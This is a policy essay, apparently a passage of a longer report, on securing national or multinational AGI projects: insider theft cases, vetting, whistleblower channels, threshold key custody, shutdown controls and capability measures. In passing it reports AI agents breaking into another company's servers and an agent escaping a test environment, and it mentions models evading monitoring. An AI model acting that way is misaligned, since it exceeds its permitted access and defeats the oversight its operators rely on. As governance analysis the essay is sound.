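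Google noticed Ding's uploads in December 2023, when he uploaded more files while he was in China. He told an investigator that he only wanted a record of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. A colleague had been scanning his badge in California so that he appeared to be at the office. Three weeks later Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of his own company. It searched his older activity only then, and found the first uploads, which were 19 months old. By then he had also downloaded the stolen files to his own computer, according to the trial evidence in the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The dates suggest he did this after signing the statement.

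In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, overturned the espionage convictions because prosecutors hadn't shown that Ding intended or knew that he would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stand, and Chhabria sentenced him to 12 months minus one day in prison, a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution, as Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reported.

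Ding had an appeal pending in October, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. That month the State Department sanctioned his company and four entities connected with MiraclePlus, a Beijing investor in start-ups (China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026)).

The damage may have been limited. The Wire China reported that prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had passed the secrets to anyone, and his lawyers said the files were personal notes. But the case is still worrying for anyone who relies on monitoring, because one of the world's most technically capable companies took 19 months to discover the theft, and a professional spy would probably be more careful than Ding. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that Chhabria's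 ruling described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

A background check when Google hired Ding in 2019 would probably have found nothing, because prosecutors say he started stealing three years later. The useful warning signs came after he was hired: a second job, almost five months in China and steady uploads. Google had some of this information, but apparently nobody put it together until Ding was about to leave.

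In a more recent case, prosecutors accuse a former OpenAI engineer of hiding a recording device in a conference room that executives used. A court ordered him to stay in custody after prosecutors argued that he had "considerable resources and ties to Saudi Arabia", according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*. No court has found him guilty. If the accusation is true, restrictions on files would not have stopped him.

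### How many leading researchers come from abroad

Strict rules on nationality would exclude a large part of the field. Nearly half of top-tier AI researchers (roughly the best 20 percent) are originally from China, according to figures from the think tank MacroPolo, cited by AI Frontiers in 2025. MacroPolo determines origin by the country where researchers took their first degree.

Among the top-tier researchers who worked in the United States, 38 percent had a first degree from China and 37 percent had one from an American university, according to data on people who published papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. So nearly two thirds had earned their first degree abroad.

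These figures are old, and they describe conference authors, many of them at universities, rather than the staff of frontier developers. They also record where people took their first degree, not their citizenship. The 38 percent therefore includes people who have since become American citizens and leaves out Chinese citizens who went to college in the United States. To know how many frontier staff a nationality rule would exclude, a government would need to know the citizenship of the people who train frontier models and have access to the weights. It could ask the companies for this information before writing any rule.

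### The case for nationality rules

Requiring an American security clearance already largely restricts staff by nationality, since normally only citizens can get one. Export law also restricts access by nationality, but less strictly. If a company shows controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's country, and the company may need a licence. Permanent residents are exempt.

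The main argument for such rules is that a foreign government may have power over its citizens, however honest they are. China's 2017 intelligence law requires citizens to assist the state's intelligence work, and officials can threaten relatives who still live there. A researcher could be loyal for ten years and then get a phone call threatening their parents, which nothing in their record would predict. American investigators also can't freely visit Chinese cities to interview former classmates or check court files. AI Frontiers warns that the government might be unable to complete checks on a large share of the people a project wanted to hire.

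Supporters can also point out that a company's logs won't show a researcher on holiday describing a training method from memory. If a project could lose most of its lead through one such conversation, even a small difference in risk between groups might matter.

But a country that can threaten its own citizens into spying can also pay foreigners to do it. If a project bars Chinese citizens, Chinese intelligence officers will look for an American with debts or a grudge. Snowden, Martin and Winner were all American, as were three of the four known spies at Los Alamos (the exception was Fuchs).

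Barring people can also help a rival directly. In 1950 the United States revoked the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a leading Chinese rocket scientist in California, because it suspected he was a communist. In 1955 it let him go to China, where he led the development of the country's missiles. A government that dismissed a large group of AI researchers might repeat this mistake with many of them.

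### The case for rules on conduct and access

The alternative is to apply the same rules to everyone and judge people by what they do. Staff would have to declare outside jobs, foreign funding and sensitive travel. Nobody could copy the weights on their own, and any researcher, American or Chinese, would lose access for failing to declare a second job. Rules like these address what Ding did. They also let a project keep its foreign staff, who have more reason to report an approach from an intelligence service if doing so won't end their careers.

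An invented example shows how much limits on access can achieve. Suppose a developer has 1,000 researchers, 380 of them Chinese citizens, and that one in 200 of the Chinese citizens and one in 1,000 of the others is a foreign agent. At first, all the researchers can copy the weights. The table shows the average number of agents with access under different rules.

| Rule | People with access | Agents with access, on average | Researchers lost |
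|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Bar the 380 Chinese citizens | 620 | 0.6 | 380 |
| Limit access to 50 people | 50 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Both | 50 | 0.05 | 380 |

The ban removes about three quarters of the risk to the weights, but limiting access removes 95 percent without losing any researchers. Agents would try to get one of the 50 posts, but they would have to be about five times as likely as other researchers to succeed for the limit to do no better than the ban. Adding the ban to the limit would reduce the risk further but lose 380 researchers.

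The example covers only the weights and assumes that the limit works perfectly. All 1,000 researchers might still know valuable training methods, and the case for a nationality rule is stronger for protecting those. A developer can divide up this knowledge to some extent, but people who can't discuss their work with colleagues do worse research.

Rules on conduct and access therefore seem better for most of the staff. The few who can access the weights, or who know the whole training method, need something stricter. Investigators could look at each person's foreign ties, including close relatives whom another government could threaten, and decide case by case. A citizen with such ties would face the same questions as a foreigner. This would be slow and intrusive, and some innocent people would lose the most interesting jobs. But it would affect dozens of people instead of hundreds, and a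 joint project could use the same method without excluding its own partners' citizens.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

A security team can struggle to tell a whistleblower from a thief, because both may take information out of an organisation without permission. Snowden's leak was a serious security failure, but it also exposed a programme to collect Americans' phone records that a federal appeals court ruled unlawful in 2015. Rules that would have prevented the leak would also have kept that programme secret for longer.

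The same conflict arose at OpenAI in autumn 2026, when it dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who worked on safety. By 1 October the company had said publicly that three employees "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. It also said its investigation had found a pattern of misconduct.

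*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that the researchers say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety. Korbak said the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the non-profit evaluator. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate how its AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another company, in July. Korbak replied that talking to METR was his job.

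Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. The three researchers wrote in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. They feared that the way OpenAI had talked about the dismissals would discourage others from disagreeing openly. They also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company.

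On 9 October OpenAI defended firing three safety researchers, saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company said it couldn't do its work without a high degree of trust, but gave no more details of what the researchers had done.

The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right, and both could be partly true, since a researcher might break a real rule while trying to give an investigator a fuller picture. OpenAI may have good reasons for not publishing the messages, such as privacy or a possible lawsuit, but its silence still does harm. Other employees know that three colleagues lost their jobs over sensitive information, at least one of them, by his own account, over contact with an outside evaluator. If they don't know what they are allowed to share,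 the safest course for them is to tell evaluators as little as possible.

Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, at the end of October to protect whistleblowers. They also asked him to keep the company's model paused until there was independent oversight.

### Protected ways to report danger

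Dissent could be harder still inside a government project. Managers could force out a critic by taking away the critic's clearance. Oppenheimer lost his in 1954, partly because he had opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. In 1988 the Supreme Court limited outside review of such decisions, ruling that the board that hears federal employees' appeals couldn't examine whether an agency had been right to refuse a clearance. A researcher who warned the public might also be prosecuted, and would have few former colleagues at rival companies to confirm the story.

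Hastings-Woodhouse's design for a national project includes a board that can overrule the project's leaders and a channel for dissent. The channel would have to resolve each concern as well as record it, and a representative could present the case so that the person who raised it stayed anonymous. The Manhattan Project lacked a duty to resolve concerns, and this mattered in July 1945, when Szilard and dozens of colleagues in Chicago signed a petition about the use of the bomb. They sent it through official channels, but it apparently never reached President Truman.

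Under this design, reports of dangerous abilities would go to the project's leadership, its auditors and a separate team that monitors risk, making it harder for one manager to suppress them. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests an emergency system modelled on CRITIC, which the US government set up in 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. But in 1979, although any official could write a CRITIC message, only the NSA could send it on. An AGI project should be wary of copying that feature, because whoever controlled the last step could stop a warning.

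The law would need to change too. One American protection covers people who report a "substantial and specific danger". That standard is hard for AI researchers to meet, because they may have a worrying test result long before they can say exactly what harm will follow. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes also protecting anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely.

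This wider protection should cover reports to people authorized to hear them, such as inspectors and members of Congress with the right clearances. It shouldn't protect someone who publishes weights or a training method, since publication could cause the catastrophe the person feared and isn't needed to prove that a model is dangerous.

Outside evaluators need their own rules because they get much of their information from the staff of the developer they are examining. The developer and the evaluator could agree in writing, before an investigation starts, which people may talk to each other, which systems they may discuss and which details must not leave the developer. If the developer later accused an employee of sharing too much, someone outside its management could check the employee's messages against that agreement before the developer dismissed anyone.

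## Can several states share a project and keep it secure?

A joint project gives foreign intelligence services more ways in. Each member brings its own officials, contractors and networks, and perhaps its own data centre, and a thief can target the weakest of them. Any member could also copy what it has legitimate access to and start a rival project. Most of the available remedies work better against outside thieves than against the state that hosts the machines.

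### Few members and a common standard

The simplest remedy is to admit few states. Hadshar and MacAskill think a project limited to the Five Eyes would have fewer problems with trust and information sharing. Even these countries can be slow to ease controls on military technology, though. The United States, Britain and Australia announced their AUKUS defence pact in September 2021, and the US government took almost three years to exempt its two partners from many of its licence requirements for military technology.

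A Five Eyes project would also leave out the four semiconductor countries among MacAskill's nine proposed founders. One compromise would give all nine a vote but restrict who learns the training methods. A government voting on a deployment needs to know what the model can do and how it performed in safety tests, but not how it was trained.

A common security standard would apply the same rules to every site and contractor, including outside firms like the one through which Urenco's designs leaked. The difficulty is checking that everyone complies. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps at least two full-time inspectors at every operating reactor site. A joint project could station inspectors from other member states at its sites in the same way. But governments would have to let foreigners examine some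 of their most secret buildings, and there are no reliable tests yet for many attacks specific to AI.

### Recognising each other's clearances

Members could also accept each other's security clearances. Each state would vet its own citizens, so a Dutch engineer wouldn't need an American investigation. NATO countries already do this for access to the alliance's secrets, and the Five Eyes have similar arrangements. Accepting each other's clearances saves time, and a government can investigate its own citizens more easily than a foreign government can.

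The weakness of a shared project is that every member depends on checks it didn't carry out. General Groves accepted Britain's assurance that the scientists it sent to Los Alamos were reliable, but one of them, Klaus Fuchs, was a Soviet spy. In 2007 Jeffrey Delisle, a Canadian naval intelligence officer with access to a network that the Five Eyes share, offered to sell secrets to the Russian embassy in Ottawa. The police didn't arrest him until 2012. Some of the other countries MacAskill proposes as founders also have less experience of vetting company staff. Japan's system for clearing private-sector workers who handle sensitive economic information took effect only in 2025.

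Mutual recognition therefore suits ordinary posts better than the few dozen that involve direct access to the weights. For those posts, a joint panel could review each candidate's file, and any founder could object if it gave reasons.

### Using a model without holding its weights

Most member governments would want to use the project's models, and they could do so through a remote data centre without holding a copy of the weights. The number of places to guard would then depend on the number of data centres, not the number of members.

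Whoever runs the data centre could read the questions that other states send to the model or cut off their access. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a possible solution in which AI chips sit in tamper-resistant enclosures, each with a second processor that enforces agreed rules. The project could load a model onto another state's sealed chips, which would run it without releasing the weights. The state could then use the model privately, and the project couldn't withdraw it.

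No such device is ready for a frontier model. Gekker and colleagues think a similar "secure weight module" is probably several years from production. They cite leading firms' estimates that protection against tampering by highly resourced states would take 18 months to four years. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) also discusses giving each party a different part of the model, so that it runs only if all of them take part. Researchers have done little work on this, and it would probably be slow across continents because every step of an answer would have to pass through several countries. Neither method would stop a member from training its own model on the shared model's answers.

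### Threshold custody step by step

Threshold custody splits a decryption key among several holders so that a set number must agree before anyone can use it. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), MacAskill sets that number at two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. It could work like this:

1. The project encrypts the weights with a key, which is a long random number. Without the key, the encrypted file is useless to a thief.
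2. A computer in a jointly inspected room turns the key into nine shares, any six of which can rebuild it. The computer then erases the key.
3. Each founder stores one share on its own territory.
4. When the project wants to run the model, it tells the founders where and for what purpose.
5. Founders that agree check electronically that the site's chips are genuine and run the approved software. They then send their shares to those chips.
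6. Once six shares arrive, the chips rebuild the key in protected hardware, decrypt the weights and erase the key again.

The second step uses a method that Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, devised. Suppose the key is 7 and any two holders should be able to recover it. The project draws a random line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and gives each holder one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13), (3, 16) and so on. Any two points determine the line and therefore the key, but countless lines pass through a single point. For a threshold of six, the project replaces the line with a curve that six points determine:

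*y* = key + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + *a*₃*x*³ + *a*₄*x*⁴ + *a*₅*x*⁵

The five *a* values are random. Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number, which ensures that five shares reveal nothing about the key. Each share is as big as the secret, so splitting a 32-byte key is much more practical than splitting a two-terabyte model.

### The six-of-nine arithmetic

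Suppose a thief has a 10 percent chance of breaking into each founder's storage, and success with one doesn't change the chance of success with another. If all nine held full copies of the weights, the chance of the thief stealing at least one would be 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 61 percent. If they each held one share instead, the thief would need at least six. The chance of getting exactly six is 84 × 0.1⁶ × 0.9³, because there are 84 ways to choose six founders from nine. Adding the chances of getting seven, eight or nine gives a total of about 0.006 percent.

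A higher threshold makes the model harder to steal, but it also makes the founders more likely to lose the use of it. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that each founder has an independent 10 percent chance of losing its share or refusing to provide it.

| Shares needed | Chance a thief gets enough | Chance too few are available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 9 | 61% | Almost zero |
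| 3 of 9 | 5.3% | 0.0003% |
| 5 of 9 | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| 6 of 9 | 0.006% | 0.8% |
| 9 of 9 | Almost zero | 61% |

With a threshold of six, the founders are about 130 times as likely to lock themselves out as to have the key stolen. Professional cryptographers have made this kind of mistake too. In 2025 their society, the International Association for Cryptologic Research, had to void its own election. Schneier recounts in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* that three trustees each held part of the key to the results, the system needed all three parts, and one trustee had lost his. The association then switched to a system that needs two of the three parts, according to Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results After Losing Decryption Key* (2025).

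A project can replace a lost share as long as six others survive. But any four founding governments can block use of the model by withholding their shares, and the project can't override them. The scheme is designed to give them this power, but during a dispute it could also stop engineers from reloading a model to study a dangerous fault.

### Shared flaws and decrypted weights

The figure of 0.006 percent is far too low because break-ins are not independent. All nine founders might buy the same storage device or run the same software. A 1 percent chance of a flaw that exposes every share at once would raise the overall risk to about 1 percent, more than 150 times as high. Using different suppliers would help. Founders should also be wary of letting AI agents approve requests for them. Gekker and colleagues warn that agents trained on similar data are likely to have the same blind spots,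 so a trick that fools one may fool the others.

Political pressure also links the holders. The Five Eyes would have five of the nine shares, so if the United States could rely on its four closest intelligence partners, it would need only one more founder to decrypt the weights.

The most serious limit is that chips have to decrypt the weights to run the model, so a thief who gets inside a working data centre doesn't need any shares. *CloakLM* (2026) describes how someone with physical access could attach a device to the connections inside a server and reconstruct a model from the data passing through them. Probing the hardware can recover weights even from chips that use confidential computing. Gekker and colleagues say such protections weren't built to withstand sustained attacks by highly capable adversaries.

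If a thief has a 10 percent chance of breaking into the one data centre that runs the model, the total risk of theft is about 10 percent, however well the founders guard their shares. Custody still cuts the risk from 61 percent, mainly by removing eight other places where a thief could find usable weights. With four such data centres, the risk rises to 34 percent.

### What the host state could do

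The United States could use police or soldiers to seize its half of the project's data centres. If a model was running at the time, its decrypted weights would already be in the chips' memory. American engineers could keep the machines on and take as long as they needed to extract the weights. If somebody switched the machines off first, the government would have an encrypted file and one share of the key.

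American officials considered a similar problem in 1946. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed an international authority that would own the world's dangerous atomic plants. It dismissed the idea that guards could stop a host country from seizing a plant, calling them "little more than a token". The authority would spread its plants among many countries. If one country seized the plants on its territory, everyone would know at once, and the others would have plants of their own. They would also have time to respond, since the country would need a year or more to make enough bombs to affect a war.

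Dispersed data centres would provide the same warning but much less time, because a state that seized one could be using it the same day. They wouldn't do much to balance power either. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) estimates that the United States controls about 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, so it could add the chips of private American companies to the half it had seized. If the other founders had stored encrypted copies of the model abroad, they could still run it, since six of the remaining eight could rebuild the key. They would keep a working AGI but probably couldn't develop it as fast as the United States.

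Each extra site gives thieves another place to attack. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) favours keeping model weights in a few places, where another party can verify that the security holds even against insiders. It warns that protection against the most capable states could take many years to build.

### Shutdown controls held by several states

MacAskill would also give the leaders of every founding state access to a kill switch for the data centres, to guard against an American takeover after the project creates AGI. If the switch works by sending a stop signal, the host can easily defeat it by cutting the cable. Chips that stop unless they keep receiving permission to run would be safer.

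Aarne and Petrie describe licences of this kind. A chip would accept only software that the required states had signed. Each version would expire after, for example, three months, and the chip would lock unless the states renewed it. A host that seized a site just after a renewal would have almost three months to use the model, perhaps long enough to build a better one. A one-day licence would reduce that to hours, but any network failure or diplomatic quarrel could then halt the project. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a majority extend an existing licence, so that one state can't halt the project by refusing to renew.

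A state might also cheat by secretly learning to bypass the locks on its own chips. It could then refuse to renew everyone else's chips and become the only state with working machines. Aarne and Petrie propose testing a random sample of about one chip in 1,000, which would have a 63 percent chance of exposing a batch of 1,000 doctored chips. But stealing a model might require tampering with just one chip, and the tests would have only a 0.1 percent chance of finding it.

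Gekker and colleagues note that in today's confidential computing, the vendor manages the hardware's own keys by default. The main vendors of AI chips are American, so the United States might be able to order a vendor to approve altered software. To prevent this, Aarne and Petrie propose putting two security processors in each device, each designed and made by a different bloc, and locking the device if their outputs disagree.

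MacAskill offers a milder version in case the United States rejects a shared switch. Each founder would own a fraction of the chips and could destroy that fraction if it thought others were breaking the agreement. If each founder's share of the chips matched its equity, the other eight could together destroy about 22 percent of the chips, which would hurt the United States but not stop it.

Shutdown also becomes more dangerous as people come to depend on a system. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) warns that anyone who gained control of the switch could threaten a whole society with it. The project could reduce this danger by developing new models and serving the public on separate machines, and putting the shared switch only on the development machines. Even then, shutdown controls can be expected only to delay a determined host.

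### The argument over technical knowledge

Hadshar and MacAskill's study of Intelsat left open how an AGI project should limit the spread of dangerous technology. A reader objected that preventing that spread would be hard, if not impossible, in a multilateral project, and that this problem might outweigh every argument for such a project.

Hadshar replied that some spread could be good, since it would keep power from concentrating, and suggested several ways to limit the rest. The project could have few members and require strong security from its contractors. Members could promise not to allow frontier development without such security, and could help developers in their own countries achieve it. The project could share some information but give founders only encrypted pieces of the weights. Hadshar also credited MacAskill with the point that countries inside the project would have less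 reason to build frontier AI themselves and perhaps publish it.

These measures protect model weights better than they protect ideas. Weights can be encrypted, but a country that left the project would take home engineers who know the project's training methods. MacAskill's point about incentives is plausible for a country that is satisfied with its share of power, but a country that expected its partners to abandon it would have a strong reason to learn as much as possible before they did.

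The project could release knowledge in stages, as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed for atomic energy. The United States would have shared basic theory during the negotiations, more once the international authority was ready to operate, and weapons research perhaps last. But an AGI project can't withhold its training methods indefinitely without weakening its members' oversight. If the partners want to be sure that nobody has given the AI a secret loyalty to the American president, some of their own experts will have to know how the project trained it.

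### Compared with a national project

A national project should be safer from outside thieves than an equally well-run joint project. It could use one vetting service and one legal system, keep its weights at a single site and tell no foreign government how it trained them. But the difference is smaller than you might expect from the number of governments involved, because a joint project can also keep its weights at very few sites. A national project would also give the allies it excluded a motive to steal from it.

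A national project lacks a check on its own government. It could copy threshold custody by dividing the key among the president, leaders of Congress, a judge and the company that built the model. But a president prepared to break the law could pressure or arrest the other holders, and would find it much harder to obtain a share of the key held in Tokyo or The Hague.

To protect its most capable model against both theft and seizure by the host country, a joint project could run the model at only one or two sites, with inspectors from other members always present, and keep encrypted copies and shares of the decryption key in the founders' own countries. Storing these there would add little to the risk of theft. If the host seized a site, the inspectors could raise the alarm at once, and the other founders could start the model elsewhere, provided they had built a data centre ready to run it.

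## Which near-term steps fit both models?

Governments would have to start preparing secure sites and training inspectors before they knew whether the project would be national or joint. Six steps seem useful in either case, and the table shows how each one does on the four-part test.

| Step | Use in a national project | Use in a joint project | Cost of undoing it | Likely reaction of rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
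| Weight security | Stops rivals from copying the model | Also stops partners from copying it | Medium: buildings and lost research time | Few public complaints, but more fear of a project they can't see into |
| Vetting by conduct and access | Catches insiders and keeps foreign staff | Lets partners' citizens take part | Low | Mild, since the rules single out no nationality |
| Incident reporting and protected dissent | Gets bad news to leaders and Congress | Warns all the partners | Low, though nobody can take back a report | Interest in any flaw that engineers haven't fixed |
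| Agreed conditions for pausing | Commits leaders before they are under pressure | Saves an argument during a crisis | Very low, perhaps too low | They may catch up, or pause too |
| Common measures of capability | Help to show how big the lead is | Give members shared facts to vote on | Low, though published scores stay public | Close study, perhaps scores of their own |
| Research on verification | Makes a later deal with China possible | Lets partners check each other | Almost none | Mostly favourable |

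### Security and vetting

Some measures for securing model weights are easier to undo than others. A manager can relax an access rule in a day, but a project can't recover the money it spends on shielded rooms, and researchers who leave because the rules slow them down may not return.

Vetting by conduct and access is easier to reverse, because it consists mostly of rules about outside jobs, travel and who may open which files. The main exception is the information investigators collect about people's private lives, which a government could promise to delete after someone leaves. A foreign partner should also be able to apply the rules to its own staff.

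### Incident reports and pauses

A duty to report incidents is only useful if staff know when it applies. For a national project, Hastings-Woodhouse would require a report at regular intervals, whenever a model shows an ability on a preset list, and whenever "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms) grows by a set factor. Under their own safety rules in 2025, OpenAI was to run new tests after a twofold increase, Anthropic after a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind after a sixfold increase. Over a 64-fold increase, OpenAI would test six times, Anthropic three times and Google DeepMind twice. A project that merged their teams would need to choose one factor, and the companies could agree on it now.

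A joint project could send the same reports to every partner government, so that none waited years to learn of a breach, as Britain did with Urenco. Each report could have two parts. The first would tell all the partners what happened and how dangerous it was. The second would contain details that could help a hacker or a competitor, and only the people fixing the problem would see it. Repealing a reporting law is easy, but any repeal should keep protections for staff who have already spoken up.

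The threshold for pausing should be higher than the threshold for reporting, so that leaders hear about a problem well before they have to stop. Hastings-Woodhouse would let engineers and leaders call an emergency pause. The project would also have planned checkpoints, where staff would have to show that the next stage was safe before starting it.

Pause rules are unusual because being easy to undo is also their main weakness. A president who can cancel a pause rule in an afternoon will be tempted to do so just when it applies. Congress could require a public explanation and a waiting period before anyone lifts a pause, and a treaty could require the partners' consent. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger of losing control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong.

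The rule for ending the pause also matters. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) compares several conditions for ending international limits, including a period without AI-related incidents and the creation of a global AI development project. A period without incidents would be weak evidence that resuming is safe, since a laboratory that has stopped work has fewer chances to cause one. Under the second condition, a pause could lead to a joint project, although a national project could also pause and then resume alone.

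### OpenAI's proposal for capability limits

Developers need a measure of capability to know when a limit applies. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity as a measure that all of them could use. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns from a very large amount of text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between eight equally likely next tokens. Lower scores are better. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of perplexity, called loss, instead. A perplexity of 8 is a loss of about 2.08.

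Eight days later, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They didn't say where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules.

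OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for shared rules so that cautious laboratories don't fall behind. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a test environment, and that it did so "at a real competitive cost". The essay doesn't propose merging the laboratories, and argues that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. But a national or joint project could use the same limits internally.

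### Anthropic's reply

On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives the details:

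- **It misses later training.** After pretraining, models practise tasks such as coding and get rewards for doing well, a stage known as reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, against 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.
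- **It is easy to game.** A developer could change its training methods so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable.
- **It could make development more dangerous.** If a limit covered only pretraining, companies would do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to give models unintended goals. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

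Kaplan would also track a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

His first objection fits the history of OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that pretraining scores changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the finished models improved enormously. He also warns that scores from different companies are hard to compare, partly because their models divide text into tokens differently.

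Comparing models by perplexity per token can be misleading because models may divide the same text into different numbers of tokens. In an invented example, two models predict a page equally well, each with a total loss of 500, but one divides the page into 250 tokens and the other into 200. The first has a loss of 2 per token and a perplexity of 7.4, while the second has a loss of 2.5 per token and a perplexity of 12.2. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would give them the same score. An outside body could calculate this score for every model on the same unpublished text, which would also make it harder for a developer to train on the test.

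That would solve the comparison problem but not the problem of later training. Kaplan's extra measures would help with that, but they are harder to apply. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers three indicators of a developer's activity that don't depend on testing a model's ability: the share of AI research done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power.

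Another approach would be to limit the computing power that companies may use to make AI more capable. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) favor a definition that still works when companies relabel their projects. They would rather count some harmless work than miss work that advances AI. If inspectors couldn't tell safety research from other research, the simplest rule would be to count everything a company does toward the limit, but that would remove its incentive to move chips to safety work.

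Who takes the measurements may matter more than which measurements they choose. The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic followed *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which Amodei (2026) argued that developers should slow their progress so that safety work can keep up. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replied that the AI industry shouldn't regulate itself, and noted that Amodei's company was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position could benefit from a limit that holds back its competitors.

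Common measures pass the four-part test if someone other than the developers runs them. A president could use them to judge the American lead, and the members of a joint project could use them to decide when a vote was due. But publishing scores helps competitors see where a developer stands, as Pachocki acknowledged. A fixed limit is riskier than a shared measure because it may stop matching the danger as training methods change, so any agreement on limits should include a review date.

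### What an agreement would need to check

Verification means checking that another party is keeping an agreement, without relying on trust. To verify a limit on training, inspectors would need to know who has large numbers of AI chips, what those chips are being used for and whether the developer's account of its training is true. If the agreement also restricted research, they would have to look for forbidden experiments that need few chips. For a joint project, they would also check that no member had made a private copy of the model's weights.

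They would need to find hidden data centres, but not every chip. MacAskill's draft treaty, for example, would ban unauthorised training runs of more than 10^27 calculations. An Nvidia H100 might perform about 4 × 10^14 useful calculations per second during training. At that speed, 10,000 hidden H100s would need almost eight years to reach the threshold, while 100,000 would need about nine and a half months. A missing shipment of 1,000 chips would therefore hardly matter.

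Better algorithms will reduce this margin. If they keep halving the required computing power every eight months, then two years from now the same 10,000 chips could produce in one year a model that would take them eight years today. The threshold would have to fall over time, and the inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller groups of chips.

### Chip records and on-chip mechanisms

Very few companies make the most advanced chips, so a register could start at the factory. It would record each chip's serial number, owner and location, and every later sale, until the chip was destroyed. Governments could start now with the records that companies keep for export controls. The main gaps would be the millions of chips already sold, smuggled chips and any chips China makes and doesn't declare. Satellites could help inspectors find large undeclared sites, because big data centres need a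 lot of power and cooling.

The chips could also confirm where they are. A trusted server sends a chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Delays in real networks make the estimate less precise. Nvidia introduced optional location software in 2025. However, a state that extracted a chip's key could use the key to sign replies from somewhere else.

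More ambitious mechanisms would count a chip's calculations, limit how many chips can work together or require renewable licences like those Aarne and Petrie describe. All depend on tamper-resistant hardware that isn't ready yet. Once it is ready, factories will still have to build the new chips and data centres will have to install them, and older chips will stay in use in the meantime.

### Inspections and whistleblowers

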